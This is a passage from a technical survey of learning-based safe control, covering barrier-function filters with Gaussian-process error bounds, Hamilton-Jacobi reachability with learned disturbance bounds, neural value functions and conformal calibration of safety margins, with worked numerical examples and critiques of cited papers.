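The right-hand side is the predicted value of $\dot h+\alpha h$. A constraint that keeps the length of a vector below a linear function is called a second-order cone constraint, and it turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program. If the error depended only on the state, the left-hand side would be a fixed number at each step and the constraint would be linear.

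A stronger action now moves the system away from the limit but also widens the margin. Suppose the error bound in the scalar example is $\sqrt{0.1^2+c^2u^2}$, where $c$ measures the uncertainty about the action's effect. At the limit, $x=1$, the action must point away from the limit with magnitude at least $0.1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$.

| Uncertainty $c$ about the action's effect | Smallest sufficient action at $x=1$ |
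|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 |
| 0.9 | 0.229 |
| 0.99 | 0.709, more than the actuator's limit of 0.5 |
| 1 or more | None |

Once $c$ reaches 1, the data no longer rule out the possibility that the action has no effect, so the filter can certify only states some distance from the limit. With $c=1.25$, it finds an admissible action only up to $x=0.88$.

Meeting the condition at one step doesn't ensure that an admissible action will exist at the next. From a state of 0.88, the condition allows $h$ to fall from 0.12 to 0.06, which puts the state at 0.94, where no admissible action satisfies the condition. The recursive feasibility proof for tube methods rules this out.

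Castañeda and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which the cone program has a solution at a given state. A simple sufficient condition is that the predicted effect on $h$ grows faster than the margin as the action grows in some direction. The filter can check this by computing one eigenvalue before solving the program. The proof relies on choosing a large enough action, but real actuators have limits and the error bound covers only a bounded set of actions.

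The test simulates a car with a target speed of 24 m/s following another car moving at 14 m/s. The following car must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of travel, so $h=z-1.8v$, where $z$ is the gap and $v$ is the following car's speed. Its true mass is 3,300 kg, but the model uses half that value. A filter based on this model violates the limit after about seven seconds.

The researchers then ran the cone program repeatedly, stopping whenever no admissible action remained and adding the new data. These stops always came before the car became unsafe. After seven episodes and 189 measurements, the program completed the task safely and performed almost as well as a filter that knew the true dynamics. Each step took about 7 milliseconds.

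The first episode ran the faulty filter until the system violated the limit, so the data collection was not safe from the start. It is also unclear whether the theorem covers the simulation, because the paper does not state the value of $\beta$ it used. With 189 measurements and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula gives a $\beta$ above 400 even if the information gain is only 1.

### Exploring when no action passes

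Unlike a simulation, which can stop, a car on the road still needs an action when the filter finds none admissible. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use such moments to collect the missing data. They assume that in every state some available action meets the true condition with a margin of at least $\varepsilon$. The filter requires a margin of $\varepsilon/2$ under the worst model error the bound allows. If no action passes, the controller applies the one for which the bound allows the highest $\dot h$. It then measures the result, updates the model and tries again.

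Each measurement is informative because it narrows a gap of at least $\varepsilon/2$ between the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates for the chosen action. The optimistic estimate clears the condition by $\varepsilon$ because the best true action does. The pessimistic estimate clears it by at most $\varepsilon/2$, since otherwise the filter would have passed the action. Under assumptions that include a known norm bound, a limited number of measurements is enough to make the filter feasible again.

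The system keeps moving while the measurements are taken, so sampling must be fast enough to finish before the system reaches the boundary. The printed theorem requires the sampling interval to exceed a threshold, but the surrounding explanation calls for fast sampling, so the inequality appears to be reversed. The number of measurements needed grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and $\varepsilon$ also sets how far the system may move. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore shortens the permitted interval by a factor of at least eight.

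Capone and colleagues tested the method on the car-following task without any prior model of the car. They used ten initial measurements only to set the kernel. The car stayed safe, and the filter no longer needed to explore after about six seconds, compared with about two seconds for a simulated quadrotor. Both runs used a sampling interval of 0.00001 seconds, or up to 100,000 measurements per second. In sets of 100 simulations, the method failed in some runs at lower sampling rates, but less often than when exploratory actions were chosen at random. The method needs no backup controller, but it depends on sensors and model updates that are much faster than usual.

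### Updating the model during operation

Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, update the model every millisecond, which is a hundred times slower. To keep the computation manageable, they use a fixed number of measurements, 100 in their examples. Half describe the system's current surroundings, and the rest retain information about other regions. Each new measurement replaces an old one that is largely redundant. Updating the previous solution takes time proportional to the square of the number of measurements instead of the cube.

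A sudden change in the model could make the filter's action jump, so the method gradually mixes the new model and error bound with the old ones. The mixed bound is still valid because the mixed model's error is at most the same mixture of the two bounds. The bound is deterministic and a special case of the formula by Lahr and colleagues.

One example limits a pendulum's angle to 45° on either side. The torque affects only the acceleration, so it does not appear in $\dot h$, the derivative of the barrier function, and the filter cannot enforce the usual condition directly. The standard remedy is to define a second function, $h_1=\dot h+\alpha_0h$, and apply the condition to $h_1$. Keeping $h_1$ positive limits the pendulum's speed near the boundary, which keeps $h$ positive. This works only if the model error enters the acceleration and not the velocity. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier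 Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) combines this construction with a cone program and derives conditions for the program to be feasible.

The pendulum stayed within its limits with both the updated and the fixed error bound, but with the fixed bound it could not follow its target near those limits. With the updated bound, it followed the target closely, and the filter eventually stopped intervening. In a second example, a wheeled robot reached its goals only when the controller used the updated model and bound throughout.

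The fixed bound was very loose, which partly explains the difference. It was about 1,005 rad/s² under the published settings, while the true model error is about 50 rad/s² for a pendulum at rest at the limit. At the boundary, countering an error as large as the fixed bound would take more than 11 N·m of torque. The tracking controller was limited to 0.35 N·m, but the filter had no limit on the torque it could add.

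### Whether the barrier function is valid

The main weakness of barrier methods is that $h$ must be valid for the true system and its input limits, which a margin for model error does not ensure. In the car-following example, for instance, when the car is travelling at 24 m/s at exactly the minimum gap and closing at 10 m/s, keeping $h$ from falling requires a deceleration of $10/1.8\approx5.6$ m/s².

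Suppose the brakes can deliver 9,900 N. With the model's mass of 1,650 kg, this gives a deceleration of 6 m/s², so $h$ appears valid at this speed. The real car has twice the mass, so it can decelerate at only 3 m/s². Even with full braking, the gap would fall up to 3.5 metres short of the required distance. Learning the true mass at this point would not help, because the filter should have slowed the car earlier. A valid $h$ must account for the braking distance.

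Taylor et al. and Castañeda et al. assume that a function valid for the model is also valid for the real system, and place no limits on the action. Capone et al. include such limits but assume a function that is valid with a margin of $\varepsilon$. Cheng et al. call the assumption of a valid safe set "significant" and note that such sets are difficult to compute.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020) search for $h$ instead of assuming it. They allow a finite list of actions and write $h$ as a weighted sum of chosen functions. A solver finds weights that meet the robust condition at a sample of states, then looks for a state where the condition fails. It adds any such state to the sample and repeats the search. If it finds none, $h$ is valid for the model, the available actions and every error within the bound.

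This security reduces performance somewhat. Jagtap and colleagues use a constant error bound, based on the largest standard deviation in the whole domain, and their condition forbids $h$ from falling at all, even far from the boundary. They also take $\beta$ from a theorem for bounded noise, although they assume Gaussian noise. The search may run forever, and a failure rules out only functions of the chosen form. If it succeeds, it gives a safe set, but not necessarily the largest one, which reachability analysis computes.

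## Reachable safe sets with disturbance bounds learned from data

The largest safe set contains every state from which some controller can prevent failure under any disturbance within its bound. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes this set by treating control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system within its limits and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst disturbance the bound allows. A controller that wins this game can also keep the system within its limits under any real disturbance within the bound.

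### The value of the game

Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest limit, counted as negative outside the limits. The score of a run is the smallest $l$ it ever reaches, so a negative score means a violation. The value function is the score when both players play optimally:

$$V(x)=\inf_{d}\,\sup_{u}\,\inf_{t\ge0}\,l(x_t),\qquad d_t\in\mathcal D(x_t).$$

Here $d$ is the disturbance and $\mathcal D(x)$ is its bound at state $x$. The opponent may react to the controller's current action but not to later ones. The safe set consists of all states with $V(x)\ge0$.

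To find $V$, a computer starts from $V(x,T)=l(x)$ at the end of a horizon $T$ and works backwards in time using a variational inequality:

$$0=\min\Big\{\,l(x)-V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_u\min_{d\in\mathcal D(x)}\nabla V(x,t)^\top f(x,u,d)\Big\}.$$

In this section, $f$ gives the rate of change of the state, including the effect of the disturbance. The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding the current distance to the limit, since a run's score can't exceed the distance at its starting point. If $V$ is below that distance, the second term must be zero, so $V$ stays constant under optimal play. With a long enough horizon, $V$ stops depending on $t$ inside the safe set.

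*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses the value function $V$ to supervise a learning policy. The policy may take any action while $V>0$. When $V$ reaches zero, a safety controller takes over and applies the action that maximises the worst-case rate of change of $V$. The value function therefore serves as a barrier function whose form the engineer doesn't have to guess.

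### The bound as a margin

Suppose a cart is at distance $y$ from a wall and moves towards it at speed $v$. Its acceleration is $u+d$, with $|u|\le1$ and $|d|\le D<1$. The worst disturbance always pushes towards the wall, so the controller can count on a deceleration of only $1-D$. The value function is

$$V=y-\frac{v^2}{2(1-D)},$$

the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. When the cart brakes fully against the worst disturbance, both distances shrink at the rate $v$ and $V$ stays constant, as the variational inequality requires.

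| Disturbance bound $D$ | Stopping distance from speed 1 | Margin compared with $D=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.714 | 0.214 |
| 0.6 | 1.250 | 0.750 |
| 0.7 | 1.667 | 1.167 |

The game used to compute the safe set includes the disturbance bound, so the set shrinks without a separate step to subtract a margin. The resulting margin varies with the state, growing with the square of the speed. At speed 2 and $D=0.2$, it is 0.5.

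If the engineer estimates $D=0.2$ but the true value is 0.3, the cart may start braking 0.625 from the wall when it needs 0.714. It can reach the wall at about 35% of its original speed and overshoot by up to 0.089. The same error of 0.1 is more harmful when the disturbance is large. Estimating 0.6 when the true value is 0.7 can leave the cart 0.417 short of the braking distance it needs.

A bound that varies with the state gives a larger safe set than a constant worst-case bound. Suppose the disturbance can reach 0.3 within 0.2 of the wall but only 0.1 elsewhere. The cart then needs a distance of 0.6 to stop from speed 1, compared with 0.714 if the engineer assumes a bound of 0.3 everywhere. Fisac and colleagues require the bound to change continuously with the state, so the jump in this example represents a steep but continuous change. They prove that intervals from a Gaussian process meet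 this requirement if its prior mean and kernel are Lipschitz continuous.

### Learning the bound in flight

Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced a procedure for learning the bound while the system operates, which Fisac and colleagues later extended. Both papers treat $d$ as an unknown but fixed function of the state, which makes it a model error. The procedure has five steps:

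1. Compute $V$ from a cautious initial bound and let the policy learn inside the safe set.
2. Subtract the model's predictions from the measured accelerations to obtain measurements of $d$.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to these measurements and take an interval around its mean as the new bound $\mathcal D(x)$.
4. Recompute $V$ and the safe set.
5. Until the next update, compare each new measurement with the bound and retreat if they disagree.

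The 2014 paper uses an interval of two standard deviations on either side, and the later paper uses a 95% interval. Neither interval is a uniform bound, so the fifth step is important.

The retreat works because the safety controller can keep the value function $V$ at or above any level $\alpha\ge0$, not just zero, as long as the disturbance bound holds on the boundary of the set $V\ge\alpha$. The state moves continuously, so it can't leave the set without crossing the boundary, where the safe action keeps $V$ from falling. For example, if the cart's bound is wrong only within 0.1 of the wall, the set $V\ge0.1$ is still safe, because none of its states is that close to the wall.

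Nobody knows in advance which $\alpha$ is valid. Akametalu and colleagues therefore start with $\alpha=0$ and raise it to the current value of $V$ whenever a measurement is more than 1.8 standard deviations from the centre of the interval, which is 90% of the way to the edge. Some false alarms are inevitable, since a Gaussian error exceeds this threshold about 7% of the time even if the model is right.

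The retreat has to begin while the cart can still stop before the wall. Suppose the true disturbance is 0.3 everywhere and the estimate is 0.2. If the controller detects the error when the cart is at speed 1 with $V=0.1$, the cart is 0.725 from the wall and can still stop. With $V=0.05$, it is only 0.675 away and cannot stop in time.

Fisac and colleagues replace the distance to the edge with a probability. After each measurement, their method updates the Gaussian process and calculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the old interval. This probability starts at 95%. If new data shift the mean by one standard deviation and leave the variance unchanged, it falls to 83%. The safety controller takes over when the probability drops below a chosen threshold.

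This check covers only the current state. A stronger version calculates the probability that the bound holds along the whole boundary of some set $V\ge\alpha$, which would give a guarantee for all time. Fisac and colleagues used the local check in their experiments because their numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. They describe the local check as a heuristic for staying out of unexplored regions, with a global guarantee only if the bound actually holds along one of these boundaries.

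### The quadrotor experiments

Both groups of experiments used small quadrotors that learned to control their altitude in a room, with the floor and ceiling as limits. In one test, Fisac and colleagues released the vehicle in mid-air with all the policy's weights set to zero. It fell until it reached the boundary of the safe set, where the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 60 seconds of learning, the vehicle roughly followed its target altitude, and it had never crashed. The disturbance bound in this test was a conservative constant of ±1.5 m/s².

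The first bound learned from data was too small in both papers. Fisac and colleagues computed it from 10 seconds of flight, and the resulting safe set was too large. Soon after this set came into use, the measured disturbances approached the learned bound, and the safety controller repeatedly intervened to keep the vehicle away from the floor. A second update, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size, and the interventions stopped. Akametalu and colleagues observed the same sequence. When data are scarce, the fitted kernel settings can be wrong as well as the mean, which may explain why the first bound was too small.

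Two experiments compared flights with and without the online check. Akametalu and colleagues started one test with a disturbance bound ten times smaller than in their other experiment. The vehicle without the check hit the ground twice. With the check, it retreated to the state with the highest computed value and stayed there until it had a new model. Fisac and colleagues turned on a fan during the flight, creating a disturbance that the model didn't include. The vehicle hit the ground repeatedly without the check and avoided the affected region with it.

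These tests are good evidence that a wrong bound can cause real crashes and that monitoring can prevent them. They are little help in estimating how often monitoring would fail, because each comparison includes only one flight with it and one without. The fan also had a stronger effect closer to the floor, so the vehicle could detect the disturbance while it still had room to retreat. A sudden gust near the floor would be a harder test.

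Frequent interventions by the safety controller can slow learning, as they can with barrier-function filters. Akametalu and colleagues added to the learning objective a penalty that grows as the system approaches the boundary of the allowed set. In a simulation of a cart that had to swing up a pole on a short track, the policy learned faster with this penalty and the safety controller intervened less often.

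### The cost of dimension

The standard method stores $V$ on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) considers a quadrotor model with ten state variables. With 50 points per variable, the grid has about $10^{17}$ points. At the paper's estimate of a millisecond per point, the computation would take around three million years.

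Three techniques make the problem manageable. Near hover, the model separates into two systems with four variables and one with two, so the computer can solve three much smaller games. When the disturbance bound changes, the computation starts from the previous value function instead of from $l$. It also runs on a coarse grid first, then refines the result. With the separation alone, an update took 3.1 hours. Starting from the previous solution reduced this to 22 minutes, and adding the coarse grid reduced it to about two minutes. During a full simulation, with other programs running, updates took 3.3 minutes on average.

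The separation is exact only when the subsystems are independent or coupled in certain ways. While the update runs, the vehicle has to wait in a smaller set that the old analysis still supports. In a simpler simulation with two state variables, the vehicle retreated from an unexpected wind near the floor. Because the new bound included the wind's upward direction, the updated safe set let the vehicle approach the floor again. A symmetrical bound based only on the wind's strength would have kept it away.

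### Neural value functions

A neural network can represent $V$ without a grid. *DeepReach* (2020), by Bansal and Tomlin, trains a network to satisfy the variational inequality at randomly chosen states and times, so it needs no examples of the correct value. The network uses sine activations because the inequality contains derivatives of $V$, which networks with more common activations represent poorly. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), memory and training time depend mainly on how complicated the value function is rather than on the number of state variables.

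Approximating the safe set with a neural network introduces an error of unknown size. *ConDR* (2026) points out that the training loss penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network may classify unsafe states as safe. It proposes learning subsolutions instead, to keep the errors on the conservative side. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) adds that the boundary of the safe set, where accuracy matters most, becomes harder to learn as systems grow more complex. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that, under technical assumptions, the learned function converges uniformly to the true one as the loss approaches zero. In practice, training stops at a positive loss, and convergence alone does not bound the error at that point.

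### Correcting the learned safe set

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, add a margin to the learned value function $\tilde V$. They look for $\delta$, the highest learned value of any state from which the learned safety controller fails, and accept only states with $\tilde V>\delta$. To estimate $\delta$, they draw $N$ random states from the current safe set and simulate the controller from each. If any runs fail, they raise $\delta$ to the highest learned value among the states that led to failure, then repeat with a new sample until no run fails.

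With confidence $1-\beta$, at most a share $\epsilon$ of the remaining set is then unsafe, provided that

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+1\Big).$$

For $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, this requires 75,683 runs per round. The Clopper–Pearson bound would require about half as many for a set fixed in advance. Repeating the test for a few rounds hardly affects the confidence because $\beta$ is so small.

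In the first example, a simulated car must stay at least 0.25 m from a point. Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training early and obtained a correction of 0.37 m, larger than the exclusion radius. With full training, the correction was practically zero. For three cars that must avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. Of a million random states from the remaining set, about five led to a collision.

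A single correction for the whole set is sensitive to outliers, because one bad region raises $\delta$ everywhere. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore allow some simulated failures and calculate how much these weaken the guarantee. Their formula is equivalent to the Clopper–Pearson bound, and they show that conformal prediction leads to the same result. In the three-car example, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the verified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, but made the permitted share of unsafe states 26 times as large.

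A region with a small share of the volume can still be wide in every dimension. In nine dimensions, a box that covers 46% of the range of every variable contains only 0.1% of the total volume. As with the sampling check of Hertneck and colleagues, the guarantee applies to randomly drawn states, not to the states a policy tends to visit.

More importantly, this correction covers only the network's approximation error. The simulations use the same equations as the training, without any disturbance, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Including them would be difficult because a successful run shows only that the controller can handle the disturbance in that run, and finding the worst disturbance means solving the original game.

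### When the bound changes after training

A neural value function is slow to recompute. Training the car example for 8,000 rounds took Lin and Bansal almost half an hour, so the full 100,000 rounds would take about six hours at the same speed. Several researchers therefore make the disturbance bound an input to the network, so the controller can look up a new safe set as soon as the estimated bound changes.

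*From Space to Time* (2025) warns that this approach does not preserve safety when the disturbance varies from place to place. In the cart example with a bound of 0.3 near the wall and 0.1 elsewhere, a controller that looks up the bound for its current position would start braking 0.556 from the wall instead of 0.6. It would look up the larger bound only once it was near the wall, too late to stop. To address this, the paper recasts variation in space as variation in time.

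Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one network for a range of road boundaries, friction coefficients and disturbance sizes, and used it as a safety filter on a full-scale vehicle driving near its handling limit. Lap times differed by only 3.1% among three versions, which suggests that the filter can transfer to new tracks with little loss of speed. Lap times don't show whether the friction and disturbance values were right, though, and a network given too small a disturbance bound will return too large a safe set.

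*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) avoids fitting a model. It estimates the second term of the variational inequality directly from recorded trajectories, using known Lipschitz constants, and expands the safe set as new data arrive. As with LoSBO, the guarantee depends on constants that the engineer has to know. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) combines this approach with Gaussian processes to obtain a probabilistic safe set.

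*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) goes furthest in replacing assumptions with data. The game between the controller and the disturbance takes place inside a world model, a neural network that predicts how a compressed description of the system will change. Earlier methods of this kind learned the disturbance's strategy, but the engineer had to choose its size. Here, the disturbance can alter the model's predictions within a set calibrated from data, so the dynamics, the disturbance bound and the value function are all learned. If a correction like Lin and Bansal's used the same world model for its simulated runs, it would catch only errors in the value function.

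## Neural-network uncertainty and conformal calibration in place of proven bounds

Neural networks can model systems that are too large for a Gaussian process or a grid, but their predictions come without an error bound. In place of a bound, designers use the disagreement among several networks or a high quantile of a network's errors on held-out data.

### Disagreement among networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. A planner can use the mean of their predictions as $\mu$ and the standard deviation as $\sigma$, and tighten its constraints by $\beta\sigma$ as if the model were a Gaussian process. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of values. Each set of weights sampled from that distribution gives a prediction, and the spread of these predictions again serves as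 $\sigma$.

Neither spread bounds the error. Write the prediction of network $i$ as

$$\hat f_i(x)=f(x)+b(x)+\varepsilon_i(x),$$

where $b$ is the error that all the networks share and $\varepsilon_i$ is the rest. The shared error cancels when the networks are compared with each other, so the spread measures only $\varepsilon_i$. Networks with the same data and architecture can easily share errors, and adding more of them doesn't reveal $b$. Samples from a Bayesian network have the same weakness, and in practice they come from an approximation to the correct distribution.

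Suppose five networks have learned the scalar system from data with $x\le0.5$. Above 0.7, the real system has an extra push of 0.15 towards the limit. The networks predict pushes of 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 there, so their standard deviation is about 0.007. With $\beta=2$ and a feedback gain of $-0.5$, the long-run margin is 0.028. But the networks' mean prediction is off by 0.14 per step, which shifts the state by 0.28 in the long run, ten times the margin.

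Networks often disagree more in unfamiliar regions, so the spread of their predictions is a useful warning. But no theorem bounds the error for a given spread.

### Limiting reliance on the model

An early method for constrained policy learning shows how disagreement took the place of a proven margin. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, first prove that a new policy's expected cost exceeds the estimate from the learned model by at most

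$$\frac{4\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big(\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2+2\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big)\Big).$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is the largest distance between the true and learned next-state distributions, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest distance between the old and new policies, and $\delta$ is the largest change one step can make to the predicted total cost.

This expression is usually far too large to use as a margin on the budget. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=1$ and both distances equal to 0.01, it is about 12. If the model's distance is 0.1, the margin is about 84, while a cost of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of only 100.

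The practical algorithm therefore leaves the budget unchanged and limits how much the policy learns from the model. It measures the networks' disagreement by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted distributions. For two Gaussian predictions with equal variance $s^2$, this is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(2s^2)$, which is zero if both networks make the same mistake. When average disagreement exceeds one threshold, the algorithm mixes in more real data. It ends each simulated run once the accumulated disagreement reaches another. Both thresholds are set from the disagreement at the start of training, so they are not calibrated against actual prediction errors.

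On three simulated walking-robot tasks, the algorithm accumulated total costs of 18,000 to 107,000 before it found a good policy within the budget, compared with 100,000 to 1.5 million for the best of three model-free algorithms. Zanger and colleagues attribute the lower totals to faster learning, and they report that their algorithm stayed within the budget slightly less consistently during training. The results support using disagreement to decide how far to trust a model, but they don't show that disagreement measures the model's error correctly.

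### Planning for the worst plausible model

LAMBDA, an algorithm from 2022, does tighten the constraint by sampling several models from a Bayesian neural network, simulating the policy in each, and requiring the highest predicted cost to stay within the budget. Under the same assumptions as for sampled Gaussian-process functions, the real cost has a one-in-six chance of exceeding the highest of five predictions. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) counts LAMBDA among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning.

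ActSafe considers every model that stays within $\beta\sigma$ of the mean prediction at all states and actions. Let $P(\pi')$ be the highest expected cost of a policy $\pi'$ under any of these models. The algorithm starts from policies known to be safe and admits a new policy $\pi$ if some safe policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$P(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d.$$

The term $D$ accounts for the difference between the two policies, much as SafeOpt accounts for the distance between two inputs. The algorithm first runs the safe policies that visit the most uncertain states, because the resulting data enlarge the safe set. It then maximises reward within that set.

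The allowance $D$ is extremely conservative. Over 100 steps with costs of up to 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, two policies whose actions differ by only 0.00001 are a distance of 1 apart. An algorithm that used the definition as written could hardly move away from its initial policies.

As and colleagues prove safety for Gaussian-process models with a known norm bound. They also present a practical variant for neural networks and camera images, and report significantly fewer violations on standard benchmarks. The proof extends to other models only if those models are "well calibrated", meaning that the intervals $\mu\pm\beta\sigma$ form a uniform bound after every episode. For Bayesian neural networks, they suggest recalibrating the intervals on data, but this makes, say, 95% of the intervals correct on average over the data, which is much weaker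 than a uniform bound.

### Training a network to predict the tube

A network can also learn the size of the error directly. Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou (2020), in *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC*, train a network that takes the current width of the tube, the nominal state and the planned action, and predicts the next width. The training data are recorded distances between the real and nominal states at successive steps. If the network predicts a width $r$ and the distance turns out to be $y$, the loss is

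$$\ell(y,r)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-r)&\text{if } y>r,\\(1-\alpha)(r-y)&\text{if } y\le r.\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.95$, the loss is 19 times as large when the tube is too narrow as when it is too wide by the same amount. The average loss is lowest when the tube contains the real state 95% of the time. At that point, widening the tube slightly lowers the loss by 0.95 per unit in 5% of cases and raises it by 0.05 per unit in the other 95%, so the average stays the same.

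Quantiles are unreliable where data are scarce. Fan and colleagues therefore multiply the predicted width by a factor that grows with distance from the training data. They set the strength of this factor and a maximum width by hand, and assume the result is well calibrated.

The theorem states that a feasible planning problem stays feasible and that the constraints hold with probability $\alpha$ at each step. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the expected loss. The proof also requires the new error to lie inside the planned tube at every step, which happens only with probability $\alpha$ each time. For $\alpha=0.95$ and independent steps, the chance that the error stays inside the tube for 100 steps in a row is 0.6%. The feasibility result is therefore much weaker than the one for classical tubes.

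In simulation, the method steered a six-state system through a field of obstacles and controlled a quadrotor. For the six-state system, the learned 95% tube was slightly narrower than an analytic one, which Fan and colleagues attribute to training data that rarely contained worst-case sequences of disturbances. The narrower tube can still be safe. In the scalar example with Gaussian disturbances of standard deviation 0.05, an analytic tube of this kind would settle at a width of 0.196 and an ideal learned one at 0.165, both wider than the 0.113 within which the error stays 95% of the time.

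### Split conformal prediction

Quantile training gives no guarantee for a finite amount of data, but split conformal prediction does, for any network, however badly it fits. The engineer trains the model on one part of the data, freezes it, and computes its prediction errors $s_1,\dots,s_n$ on the rest, the calibration set.

The guarantee requires the calibration errors and the next error to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but successive errors within one run usually do not, because each state depends on the previous one.

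Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the errors, apart from ties. It is no larger than the $k$-th smallest calibration error if its rank is at most $k$, which has probability $k/(n+1)$. To keep the probability of a miss at or below $\alpha$, the engineer therefore uses

$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

With 199 calibration errors and $\alpha=0.05$, $k=200\times0.95=190$, so the margin is the 190th smallest error.

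A plan of ten steps needs ten such margins. If all ten must hold together with probability 95%, each can have a miss probability of 0.5%. Then $k=199$, and each margin is the largest error in the calibration set. With eleven steps, $k$ is 200, and no finite margin satisfies the formula. Recording one number per run is often better, such as the largest error over all its steps, perhaps after scaling each step by its typical error. The 190th smallest of 199 such numbers covers the whole run, and only the runs have to be exchangeable.

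The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets. Some sets contain mostly small errors and give a margin that is too small. With 199 errors, about one set in ten gives coverage below 93%. An engineer who wants at least 95% coverage from 99% of calibration sets needs to use the 196th smallest error as the margin.

Coverage is an average over states, as with the sampling checks on neural controllers. If one state in ten lies close to the limit, a margin with 95% coverage could fail in half of those states.

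### Conformal margins for a building

Xu and colleagues train a heating policy against conformal margins. Their simulated building has four flats with two temperature zones each. Every 15 minutes, the policy sets four thermostats, aiming to minimise the electricity bill while keeping all eight zones between 19 and 24 °C. A neural network predicts the temperatures, and its predictions serve as inputs to the next stage.

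To calibrate the margins, the network is run forward under recorded thermostat settings, and the largest error across the eight zones is noted at each stage. The conformal formula with $\alpha=0.01$ then gives one margin per stage. The policy is trained with provisional margins, and the final margins are computed from an independent data set once the model is frozen.

In one version, the model and the policy train together, and the margins over a one-hour plan are 1.17, 1.73, 2.09 and 2.35 °C. The permitted range is 5 °C wide, so taking the last margin off both ends leaves 0.3 °C. For two-hour plans, the margins left no permitted temperature at some stage in 76 of 80 training configurations.

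The table shows results for one simulated winter week, with settings chosen to push the controllers towards the limits. Violations are given in degree-hours, which combine size and duration, not as rates.

| Controller | Violation without margins (°C·h) | Violation with margins (°C·h) | Bill without margins | Bill with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online predictive control | 15.3 | 0.09 | €223 | €229 |
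| Policy, model trained first | 55.4 | 0 | €197 | €247 |
| Policy, model trained jointly | 277.1 | 0 | €200 | €249 |

The margins clearly work in this test, but they raise bills under the policies by about 25%. Bills rise less under predictive control, perhaps partly because that controller can exceed the tightened limits and incur a penalty.

The formal guarantee covers only the next 15 minutes. A separate sample gives, with 99% confidence, a lower bound $p$ on the probability that the first predicted temperatures meet the tightened limits and the thermostat settings are admissible. The real temperatures and settings then meet the original limits with probability at least $p-0.01$. This bound had a median of 0.814 and never exceeded 0.864 for the jointly trained policies, and it was practically zero for the others.

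A week has 672 control steps, so even a bound of 0.864 would allow violations in about 90 of them. The simulated week is much more encouraging than the certificate, but it is only one week. Subtracting 0.01 also assumes that average coverage holds for the particular calibration set and that the calibration errors are exchangeable with those in operation. The second assumption may not hold, because the calibration errors come from recorded thermostat settings, while the trained policy chooses its own.

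### When the margin changes the data

A policy trained against a margin visits different states from the policy that produced the calibration data. The model may be less accurate in those states, which would make the margin too small.

Suppose again that the error per step in the scalar system can reach $0.1+0.2|x|$. The correct margin is 0.6, with the nominal state at 0.4. An engineer who doesn't know this runs the system, measures the largest deviation, uses it as the margin, and repeats. A margin $m$ lets the policy hold the nominal state at $1-m$, where the deviation can grow to

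$$\frac{0.1+0.2(1-m)}{0.3}=1-\tfrac23m.$$

With no initial margin, repeated calibration gives margins of 1, 0.33, 0.78 and 0.48, which slowly approach 0.6. A margin of 1 keeps the policy at zero, where errors are small, so the next calibration gives 0.33. That margin is correct for the data collected at zero, but it lets the policy move to 0.67, where the deviation reaches 0.78 and the state can rise to 1.44.

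If the error grew by 0.25 per unit of state, the margin could alternate between 0.5 and 0.9 forever. Averaging the old and new margins would give the correct value of 0.7 in one step.

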